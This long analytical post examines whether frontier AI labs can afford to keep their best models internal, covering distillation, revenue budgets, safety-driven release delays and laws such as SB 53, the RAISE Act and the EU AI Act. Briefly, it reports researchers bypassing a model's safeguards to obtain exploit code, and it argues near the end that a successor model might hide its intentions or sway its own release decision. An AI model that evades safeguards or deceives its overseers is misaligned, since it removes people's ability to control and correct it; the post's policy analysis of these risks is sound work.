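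If an exchange produced about 2,000 tokens of output, 16 million exchanges would produce 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, the price of output from Anthropic's Opus models, that would have cost $800,000. Agentic exchanges may run much longer, but even ten times as much would be cheap next to the research that produced Claude. 32 billion tokens is enough to make a real difference in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason and use tools, but far too little to replace pretraining, which uses trillions. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to about 300 million tokens, which probably explain little of what DeepSeek's models can do.

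Timing raises another doubt, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only a few weeks when Moonshot released a close rival, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on Fable's answers in the last few weeks, but most of the model's ability must have come from elsewhere, perhaps including older Claude models. Big Technology, introducing an interview with the writer Grace Shao, attributes Chinese labs' progress to talent, specialisation, open collaboration and fierce competition.

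Anthropic also acknowledges that frontier labs routinely use distillation on their own models, and Fortune (2026) described the line between theft and standard industry practice as blurred. This ambiguity affects whether a lab can protect itself by other means more than it affects how much the lab gains by withholding its model. If courts and governments won't stop copying, withholding the model is the surest protection left.

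Copying probably helps rivals, mostly by saving them months of work on skills the leader has already shown to be possible. If it lets a rival catch up in five months instead of seven, keeping the model private adds at most two months to the leader's advantage. A lab can get part of that benefit while still selling the model, by hiding its reasoning, checking customers' identities and watching for repetitive prompts. It can also sell only to approved organisations, which are easier to watch than thousands of anonymous accounts. The benefit of complete secrecy is therefore only the extra delay it adds to these defences, and it would not stop rivals from hiring the lab's staff or making the same discoveries themselves.

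### Selling products instead of access

Big Technology argued in July 2026 that the best strategy depends on the size of a lab's lead. If one or two labs are far ahead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several labs are about level, access becomes cheap and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products. It said OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, with a narrow lead that favoured keeping their best models for building products. It expected labs to be competing on products soon anyway, because open-weight models from China and heavy spending by Google, Meta and SpaceX were helping competitors catch up.

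Epoch AI has argued that frontier models have only a small lead, which makes it hard to keep a market advantage at a fixed level of capability, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer better services, such as integration with customers' software. Restricting a model also strengthens the lab's own tools. Customers value Cursor because it lets them switch between suppliers' models, but Cursor can't offer a model that its maker won't sell. *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are locking up their latest models* suggests that some customers would then move to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

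But a narrow lead also gives a lab little time. The leading labs' products were about one to three months apart in 2026. A lab that built an accounting program with an exclusive model could expect competitors to have an equally good model within a few months, and they could then build a similar program. The strategy works only if early customers tend to stay. Customers are more likely to stay with a program that holds their company's records than with a model they can replace by changing a line of code.

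Labs may also be bad at running businesses in other fields. One frontier lab researcher told Field and colleagues that labs have "incredibly less domain expertise in every other field apart from AI" and strong incentives to trade with the rest of the world. A hospital software company, for example, knows which features doctors need and already has hospitals as customers. A lab that sells the company access to a model earns some money from that knowledge without having to develop it.

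The gain also depends on whether the lab's products run the model. Claude Code does, so each new user takes up chips, and a rival can train on the code it writes. A lab that sells its best model only through such a tool therefore loses most of the savings in computing and some of the secrecy. An accounting program that the model writes once and that runs on ordinary computers avoids both problems. But most of what labs sell today requires the model to keep running.

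Big Technology acknowledges that the lab would probably lose API revenue, which is a serious worry for companies about to sell shares to the public. If the API provides a share s of revenue and the lab loses a fraction f of it, product revenue must grow by a fraction f × s / (1 − s) to make up the loss.

| API revenue lost | Rise in product revenue needed if the API is half of sales | If the API is 80% of sales |
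|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 200% |
| All of it | 100% | 400% |

The bottom row is too pessimistic for a lab that keeps selling a competitive trailing model. Anthropic sold only Opus and smaller models to the general public while it restricted Mythos Preview, and its API business did not collapse. A loss of 10% to 20% is more plausible as long as no rival has a clearly better product, and a lab with popular tools could offset that loss. If a rival released a clearly better product, the lab's losses would grow toward those in the bottom row, and quickly if most of its revenue came from the API.

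Sam Altman rejected the idea and said everyone should have the technology, because "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." Customers and staff could hold OpenAI to that statement, which makes it some evidence of the company's plans, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under financial pressure. OpenAI was already using unreleased models internally, and Altman's statement is compatible with long delays if everyone eventually gets the model.

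### What researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether labs would sell a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research or keep it to themselves. They invited 182 people, and 25 agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found ten of the 25 through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations, and the rest through published papers and conference workshops.

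Of the twenty who gave a clear answer, ten expected labs to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six said it would depend on factors such as government action or the company. The paper's abstract gives a much higher number, with 17 of 25 expecting advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use" at AI companies or governments.

The two counts don't match. Even if all six mixed answers are counted as expecting internal use, the total is only 16, so at least one of the 17 must have been among the four who expected release or the five whose answers were unclear. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The abstract's wording is broader, since it includes use by governments and a gradual trend, and someone could expect labs to reserve more of their systems while still selling many of them. The methods may differ too. Anthropic's Claude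 sorted the transcripts for the count of 20, while the first author identified the paper's themes by hand, without a second person to check them. The safest reading is that ten of the 25 clearly expected internal use and up to seven more expected it in some form.

The researchers also counted how many interviews raised each reason.

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a competitive advantage | Internal use | 12 |
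| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security and preventing copying | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Public release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Public release | 7 |
| Business model and culture | Public release | 6 |
| Value of outside expertise | Public release | 4 |
| Secrets would leak or others would find them | Public release | 3 |

A person could raise reasons on both sides, so the counts show which reasons people thought of, not how much weight they gave them. Limited computing power and the need for money came up equally often. A startup founder made the bluntest case for release, saying that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and that "holding a model back is expensive". Competitive advantage came up most often. That fits Anthropic's later decision to block help with pretraining better than it fits the savings in chips.

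The sample was small and chosen partly through acquaintances, so the proportions are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The interviews also took place before Mythos Preview, when restricting a finished flagship model for months was still mostly hypothetical. Some participants expected labs that depend on API revenue to have less freedom to withhold models than labs inside large technology companies. But the best-documented case of withholding since the interviews comes from Anthropic, which depends heavily on selling access to its models.

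## Can sales of trailing models pay for the next frontier model?

The accounts in Anthropic's stock market prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, are the best public evidence on this question. They show a loss of $80 billion in the first half of 2026. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains that most of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), which used no cash. Without that and other non-cash charges, Anthropic made a profit of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash, and its capital spending was only $482 million.

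Sales therefore paid for Anthropic's research in those six months with some money left over, even though from late February its staff had a better model than its customers did. But the next generation of models will cost far more than the last.

### What current sales cover

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Computing and infrastructure | Computing per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
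| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | – | $3.0 billion | $1.45 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% | $3.4 billion | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | $5.6 billion | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | $9.9 billion | $0.58 |

The revenue figures come from Sacra's *Anthropic*, which draws on the amended prospectus of 2 November. The computing figure for late 2025 is calculated from a ratio that Tully gives, and the figure for early 2026 is the nine-month total minus the later quarters.

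The accounts combine the cost of serving customers with the cost of training and research, but they do put an upper limit on the cost of serving. In the second quarter, all of Anthropic's computing cost 48 cents per dollar of revenue, and some of that went to research, so serving customers must have cost less than 48 cents. If it cost 40 cents, then every $100 of revenue in the third quarter paid for $40 of serving and $18 of research computing. The adjusted operating margin, which excludes the cost of pay in shares and charitable donations, was 15%, so another $27 went on salaries and everything else.

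On these figures, Anthropic could have raised its spending on research computing 1.8 times, from $18 to $33 per $100 of revenue, before losing money. But its total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If research computing grows equally fast, the $18 will become $72 in a year, and sales at the third quarter's level would cover a little under half of that.

Sacra reports that the company has $69.8 billion of purchase and lease commitments due in the twelve months after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, the company would bring in $68 billion over four quarters, which would almost cover these commitments but leave nothing for staff.

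OpenAI's sales cover less of its computing spending than Anthropic's do. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. If it kept climbing at the same pace to December, OpenAI would take in roughly $35 billion in 2026, about 70% of the $50 billion Epoch AI gives for its computing spending that year. Josh You finds that this spending triples each year. Another tripling would bring it to $150 billion in 2027, nearly four times the August 2026 run rate. OpenAI's revenue figures come from outside estimates and reports, so these shares are much rougher than Anthropic's.

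Neither company can forecast its revenue with much confidence. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that Anthropic expected as much as $18 billion for 2026. It earned almost that much in the third quarter alone. It has to order chips long before it knows what customers will buy, and Tully calculates that 70% of the contracts in the first filing, by value, were non-cancellable. A lab that lost revenue by selling weaker models would still owe most of the money it had committed.

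Anthropic lists access to computing among its main risks. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply much of its computing, also compete with it and could put their own needs first. Two other risks in Sacra's account bear more directly on holding models back. Stronger safeguards can delay releases, and large customers can switch models. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so revenue would drop noticeably as soon as a few of them left.

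### A budget for a lab that trails

Take Anthropic's third quarter as the starting point and call its revenue 100. Suppose the lab now sells a model that is L years behind its internal best, while a rival sells one as good as that internal best. The lab's revenue R and its cost of serving customers S are

R = 100 × p × k × u

S = 40 × k × u × c

Here p is the price per token compared with today's, k is the share of customers who stay, u is how much each of them uses compared with today, and c is the cost of serving a token compared with today's. The assumptions are:

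- The price of a given ability falls fivefold a year, so p = 5^(−L). A factor between 3 and 10 seemed reasonable for a well-known lab.
- A lab that is a year behind keeps 60% of its customers, so k = 0.6^L. This is within the range of half to two-thirds suggested by OpenAI's experience from 2023 to 2025.
- Customers use more when the price falls, with an elasticity of −0.5, so u = p^(−0.5).
- The lab sells new, small models distilled from its best one, which cuts the cost of serving a given ability fourfold a year, so c = 4^(−L).
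- Research computing stays at 18 and other costs at 27. The lab therefore needs 45 after paying for serving.

The bottom row of the table covers a lab whose trailing model is still the best on the market. The lab keeps its price and its customers, but gives up the premium it could have charged for a better model. The figures are based on the assumptions that revenue falls by 8% for every three months of lag, the midpoint of the 6% to 10% range estimated earlier for losing Fable 5, and that customers use the same number of tokens.

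| | Selling the best | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token (p) | 100% | 67% | 45% | 20% |
| Customers kept (k) | 100% | 88% | 77% | 60% |
| Use per customer (u) | 100% | 122% | 150% | 224% |
| Revenue (R) | 100 | 72 | 52 | 27 |
| Cost of serving (S) | 40 | 30 | 23 | 13 |
| Left after serving, if a rival sells a better model | 60 | 42 | 29 | 13 |
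| Left after serving, if no rival does | 60 | 64 | 65 | 62 |

A lab whose product is three months behind a rival's has 42 left and needs 45 to cover today's costs. At Anthropic's size, the shortfall would be a little over $2 billion a year. A lab six months behind can cover less than two-thirds of its costs, and one twelve months behind can cover less than a third.

If no better model is on the market, the lab ends up with slightly more money than it has today, because it saves more on serving than it loses by giving up the premium on its best model. The lab can therefore afford to withhold that model, but the saving is not a reason to do so, since it could also cut serving costs by selling small models alongside its best one. The twelve-month figure is hypothetical, because no lab had close to that long a lead over its nearest rival in 2026.

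Changing one assumption at a time in the six-month case shows which of them matter most.

| Change to the six-month case | Left after serving |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| No rival sells a better model | 65 |
| Price falls threefold a year | 38 |
| Price falls tenfold a year | 16 |
| The lab keeps all its customers | 37 |
| The lab keeps selling its old large model, so serving gets cheaper only 1.3-fold a year | 11 |

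The result depends most on whether a rival sells a better model. No other change in the table lifts the lab above 45. The speed of the price decline matters second most, ahead of how many customers leave. Even keeping every customer wouldn't make up for having to charge less than half of today's price.

This budget probably overstates how much a trailing lab would lose, because it counts some of the losses twice. A lab that cuts its price to match the market should keep some of the customers who would otherwise have left. If it instead keeps its old models' prices unchanged, as labs tend to do, it would protect revenue per token but lose more customers. Assuming that no customers leave raises the three-month result to 47, just enough to cover today's costs.

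### Paying for growth

A lab that only wanted to repeat this year's research could almost afford to sell models three months behind a rival's. But frontier labs want to do several times as much research next year. Suppose spending on research computing has to quadruple, from 18 to 72, and other costs double, from 27 to 54. The lab then needs 126 left over after paying to serve its models. If sales and serving costs grow at the same rate, sales must grow by a factor of 126 divided by what the lab has left after serving costs now.

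| Growth in sales needed within a year | Selling the best | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells a better model | 2.1-fold | 3.0-fold | 4.4-fold | 9.4-fold |
| No rival does | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.0-fold |

*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) sets out two paths for Anthropic's sales over the next four quarters. If sales keep growing at the third quarter's pace, they would total $193.6 billion, and quarterly revenue would end up 4.6 times its current level. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, sales would total $81.7 billion, and quarterly revenue would end up only 1.2 times its current level. A lab selling models six months behind its best could barely fund a fourfold increase in research on the fast path, and even a lab selling its best model could not fund it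 on the slow path.

Market growth therefore matters at least as much as the lag. You and Bye distinguish between growth due to better models and growth due to diffusion, and think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if models stopped improving tomorrow. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers supports this. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times that of a year before, so perhaps two-thirds of it came from existing customers.

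But those customers were also getting better models all the time, so we can't tell how much of the 900% came from diffusion and how much from progress. You and Bye suggest that the surge of 2026 may have begun when coding agents became good enough to be really useful, around the release of Opus 4.5 in late 2025. A lab could support itself for some time as more customers adopt an ability like that, but eventually it would have to sell the next one, or somebody else would. A trailing lab also has to keep its share of a growing market, since spending by the customers it loses would help fund a rival's research.

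Research may also take a growing share of the total. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) and his guest Dylan Patel, of SemiAnalysis, discuss labs shifting computing from serving customers to training as AI gets closer to improving itself. If that happens, research computing would grow faster than total spending, and the growth rates in the table would be too low.

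A lab can spend savings while it trails a rival. At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. If it were six months behind a rival, its sales would be about $35 billion a year. It has $69.8 billion in commitments for the following year and about $18 billion in other costs, so it would be $53 billion short. After that year, its commitments average about $116 billion a year through the end of 2030. With flat sales, the money would run out in a little under two years. Anthropic could make it last somewhat longer because, according to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in commitments is conditional or terminable. However, nearly all of that $213.8 billion falls due after September 2027.

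A lab could also raise money from outsiders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Anthropic's lenders were relying on its future sales, and most of them wanted Broadcom or Google to share the risk. Hoffman's *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (2026) found that fear and exasperation were growing among the industry's lenders by October. They would probably be much less willing to lend to a lab whose revenue had stopped growing. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab have more freedom to sell a weak model for a few years because they can draw on their parent companies' profits.

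### Selling Opus while Mythos went to partners

Anthropic came close to testing this in the spring of 2026. From April it offered Mythos Preview only to partners, and Fable 5 was on sale for only three days before the end of June. For almost all of the second quarter, ordinary customers could buy only Opus and smaller models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were about three to five points behind Fable 5, or two and a half to four months of progress at the pace since 2024. That gap is closest to the budget's case of a lab that trails by three months.

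Revenue grew 144% that quarter, slightly faster than in the quarter before. The run rate shows growth in more detail, since the company has announced it several times. The Hacker News thread *Anthropic raises $65B in Series H funding at $965B post-money valuation*, posted by meetpateltech, collects the statements from the spring. The July figure comes from a press report that You and Bye cite, and the October figure is Sacra's estimate.

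| Date | Anthropic's run rate | Who could use its best model |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | All customers, as far as is known |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | Staff |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | Staff and partners |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | All customers, apart from Model 2 |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion | All customers, apart from unreleased models |

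From the end of 2025 to 6 April, Anthropic's run rate grew by about 46% a month. At that pace it would have reached $41 billion on 1 May and $58 billion on 28 May. On 28 May, Anthropic announced that it had passed $47 billion "earlier this month". That figure is within the projected range, so growth did not clearly slow or speed up in the first weeks of restricted access.

Anthropic also beat its forecast for the second quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites a projection of $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit, and the company took in $11.6 billion and made $974 million. But investors saw the projection alongside the results for the first quarter, which ended a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic had decided on a restricted release by then, so the forecast probably allowed for it.

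The number of Anthropic customers spending more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900 in September 2026. Anthropic has not given a count for the spring, so outsiders can't tell whether sign-ups slowed while Mythos was restricted. Its contracted future revenue rose from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September, which rules out large customers leaving in large numbers over the summer.

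Holding Mythos back probably cost Anthropic some sales. If a general release would have raised sales by as much as Fable 5's later share of spending suggests, Anthropic gave up between $0.7 billion and $1.3 billion in the second quarter. It could afford to, since its adjusted operating margin that quarter was 19%, higher than the margin it published for the next quarter.

### Why the test was an easy one

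Rivals put little pressure on Anthropic in those months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was about as good as Fable 5 on one index from late April, but on another no competitor came close until July. Anthropic was therefore mostly selling a trailing model that was still among the best available, and the budget predicts little harm in that case. Its results are almost no evidence of how a lab would do if its customers could buy something clearly better elsewhere.

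Customers also had reason to wait. Anthropic said on 28 May that it would release models of Mythos's class to everyone within weeks, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026). A company that expects a better Claude by the summer has little reason to rewrite its software for another supplier in May. A lab that announced it would never sell its best model couldn't count on customers to wait in the same way.

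Some of the largest potential buyers weren't affected, because the partners included big technology and Wall Street companies. Anthropic has not published what they spent. Even if Mythos brought in a tenth of second-quarter revenue, the rest would still have grown by 120%, so the partners' spending can't explain most of the growth. Their inclusion may explain why none of Anthropic's biggest customers complained publicly.

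The shortage of chips makes the result much harder to interpret. Just before Mythos Preview was announced, Axios reported that Anthropic's capacity was not keeping up with demand and that paying customers faced usage limits and outages. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that the outages had pushed some companies to competitors. A lab with more customers than it can serve loses little money if a few leave for a better model, because other customers use the freed chips. Anthropic also began adding capacity from SpaceX in May. Some of the second-quarter growth may come from having more chips, but not most of it, since spending on computing rose by 64% while revenue more than doubled.

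The same policy would have cost more if labs had had spare chips, so the chip shortage is a flaw in the test. But labs have been short of chips for much of the time they have had models worth withholding, so the shortage is also a normal condition of the business.

Revenue growth slowed after Fable 5 returned to the market, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Anthropic estimates that price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million, but without them growth would still have been only about 52%. If many customers had been holding back spending until they could buy a Mythos-class model, there should have been a jump in the third quarter.

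Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models being relatively weaker, OpenAI's impressive Astra, Fable's rules on keeping customers' data, and perhaps the summer. Axios reports that the September update cut the model's interventions on medical and biology questions by 85% and let companies avoid data storage, so Anthropic evidently thought the refusals and data rules mattered.

Mowshowitz also notes that people disliked Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the models on sale during the restriction. A company that grew tired of them in May might have tested OpenAI's models in June and moved its spending in August. Part of the third quarter's slowdown would then be a delayed effect of withholding Mythos, and the second quarter's accounts would understate what the policy cost. No public figures can separate this effect from that of OpenAI's summer releases. Astra can't account for much of the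 slowdown, because it went on sale only in September, with less than a month of the quarter left.

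## How do safety limits and laws change what is released?

Anthropic could afford to keep Mythos Preview from ordinary customers while it sold Opus, but its stated reason for doing so was fear of what attackers would do with the model, not saving money. Whether a lab withholds its best model for safety or for commercial reasons, customers can't buy it and the lab has to rely on revenue from weaker ones. A safety delay also gives the lab the same private research advantage as a commercial delay, unless it stops the lab's own staff from using the model too.

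At least four such delays happened in 2026, and they differed a good deal in how far they restricted the lab itself.

| Delay | Effect on customers | Known effect inside the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, from February | 15 weeks from first staff use until a comparable model went on sale | None after an initial 24-hour review |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days | Foreign employees lost access |
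| Limited preview of GPT-5.6, 26 June | 13 days until general release | None announced |
| Astra, 7 August | First launch 27 days later; the original date is unknown | OpenAI paused some work and slowed development |

### Safeguards for Mythos

Anthropic said in its April announcement, quoted by Willison, that it did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class to everyone. It first needed safeguards that could "detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs", and it planned to test them on a new Opus model, where a failure would do less harm.

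The main safeguards on Fable 5 were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. Outside testers then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. They found none, although the UK's AISI made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests because more accurate ones would have taken longer to build. Even so, more than 95% of early sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

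Anthropic was also short of chips. It planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge for each use until it had more capacity. The safety explanation is still credible, because Anthropic put a lot of staff time into the safeguards and released Fable 5 once it judged them good enough. But a company with two reasons for holding a model back will probably emphasise the more flattering one. If building safeguards took most of the fifteen weeks, later delays could be shorter, since much of that work carries over to the next model.

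### OpenAI slows Astra

With Astra, OpenAI placed more restrictions on its own researchers. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Critical is a level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out what OpenAI must do when a model becomes dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI also slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

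OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) followed on 1 September with the firmer judgement that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the critical level. When it launched two days later, OpenAI restricted access to the model's strongest cyber tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports a warning that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, in which case a task sent through the API would stop.

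OpenAI's framework applies during development, so the delay reduced Astra's use inside the company as well as outside. But a lab that pauses work on one model can still make progress with its other models.

Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that month that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, a position that Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* contrasts with OpenAI's pause. Anthropic had once committed to pausing development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

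Anthropic had also slowed down by November. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the goals its developers intend). If anything, such a delay narrows the gap between internal and public models, because the lab's next internal model arrives later while its products keep improving. But it may not slow research much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

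### Two interventions from Washington

The US government's order of 12 June came after Amazon researchers bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found that they could do the same tasks. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but it named the models, so others could check it.

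The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used this power for chip sales to China, but had never applied it to every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that export law normally covers technology transfers, whereas this order covered merely using a model.

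*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that the order also barred foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic from using the models. American staff could still use both, so the company's research kept most of its advantage over the public, while customers lost Fable 5 altogether. In a statement quoted by the British radio station LBC, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Labs would then have kept building stronger models for their own use while putting nothing new on sale.

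Anthropic settled the matter by training another classifier, which blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to any model that substantially advances capabilities relevant to national security.

OpenAI's restrictions were formally voluntary, but it is hard to call its agreement entirely free when the government had taken a rival's product off the market two weeks earlier. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the group at around 20 organisations and reports that the government cleared Mythos 5 for roughly 100 companies and agencies on the same day. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as below the critical level for cybersecurity. It objected to the process becoming "the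 long-term default", because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them.

An executive order of 2 June told federal agencies to set up a more regular process. Fortune (2026) describes it as a voluntary framework in which companies give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before broader release. This need not delay release further if government testers work at the same time as the lab's own. If they start only after the lab has finished, customers wait up to 30 days longer for a model that staff already have.

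### What three laws require

The main laws on frontier models are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. All three impose duties before release and apply to internal models to some extent, though the EU's law does so much less.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
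| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵, for the strictest duties |
| Before release | Publish risk assessments, evaluation results and the role of outside evaluators | Much the same | Notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure the model |
| Internal use | Published safety framework must cover it; regular summaries of its risks go to the state | Follows California closely | Mostly exempt if purely internal |

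The fullest duties under SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before releasing a frontier model, they must publish a transparency report on its catastrophic risks. They must also publish a framework explaining how they review those risks before using a model extensively in-house, and how they manage the risk that a model used in-house evades human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the state may learn about a model like Model 2 without the public knowing.

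The RAISE Act, as New York amended it in 2026, takes most of its wording from the Californian law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. Both laws can cover an incident involving a model that nobody outside the lab has used.

In Europe, a company's duties depend more on whether it puts a model on the market. The AI Act exempts research and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts a model that a company develops and uses for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Lawyers could dispute whether a private teacher model is essential to the product distilled from it. But a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can be well before release. Labs that sign the voluntary code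 of practice also agree to protect their models from theft throughout each model's life.

None of the three laws makes a lab ask permission before its staff use a new model, or makes them wait.

A lab that sells distilled models could avoid some release duties. The student it sells may be too small for the strictest duties, and release duties may not apply to the teacher if the lab never sells it. In the earlier example of a teacher with 300 billion active parameters, training the teacher took 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold. Making the student took 7.8 × 10²⁴, including running the teacher on the student's training text, which is below it. If both took ten times as much computing, the teacher would also be above the Californian threshold, and the student would again fall just short. Regulators could close this gap by counting the teacher's own training towards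 the student's total.

### Do release duties widen the gap?

*Beware delaying public deployment* lists all three laws among policies that have delayed or could delay public releases. The reasoning is that if a company has to do extra work before it sells a model but not before its staff use it, that work lengthens the release lag. A company that finds the work too much trouble might not sell the model at all.

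The best data on regulatory delays comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the research organisation GovAI of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases to regulation. Most of those 56 involved data protection law, and the study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model came late to either market.

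The study compares Europe with America, so it would not detect the effect of a law that made a company postpone its launch everywhere. It also ends before the AI Act became enforceable. It is therefore good evidence that the Act had not yet made Europeans wait longer than Americans, but weak evidence about the release lag itself.

SB 53 probably hasn't added much to the lag either. The leading labs already wrote long system cards before it took effect, and in the first nine months of 2026 they released new flagship models about every seven weeks. A company that already tests its models and writes up the results needs only days to turn them into a transparency report.

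Decisions by the labs and the executive branch had much larger effects. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart of Anthropic's models to calculate the average gap between the company's best internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The gap was about 5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or 5.4 after allowing for Fable 5's withdrawal. At the conversion rate Mowshowitz used for Model 2, 5 points is a little over three months of progress. The government's order added the other 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the average gap, and nearly all the rest came from choices that no law required.

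Release duties therefore widen the gap, but these laws seem to have had only a small effect so far. The effect could grow if a law required months of outside testing before release and nothing before internal use.

Liability could also widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that internal use does not directly harm customers, so the threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to delay selling a model but much less reason to restrict its staff's use of it. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, arguing that liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

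### Why delaying only the release may be a mistake

*Beware delaying public deployment* mainly argues that the risky step is letting one AI system do the research to build a more capable successor, and that delaying the successor's release does nothing about this risk. If the first system has bad goals, or serves the goals of a few people, it can pass them on. By the time the lab is deciding whether to release the successor, the successor may be able to hide its intentions or influence the decision.

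A large gap between internal and released models also causes other problems. Governments and the public don't see which AI capabilities are coming, a few people have abilities that nobody else has, and outsiders can't use the best models for safety research or defence. The post recommends against delaying release unless the lab also slows development and internal use, or the delay helps bring about those wider limits, as a first restriction on sales might.

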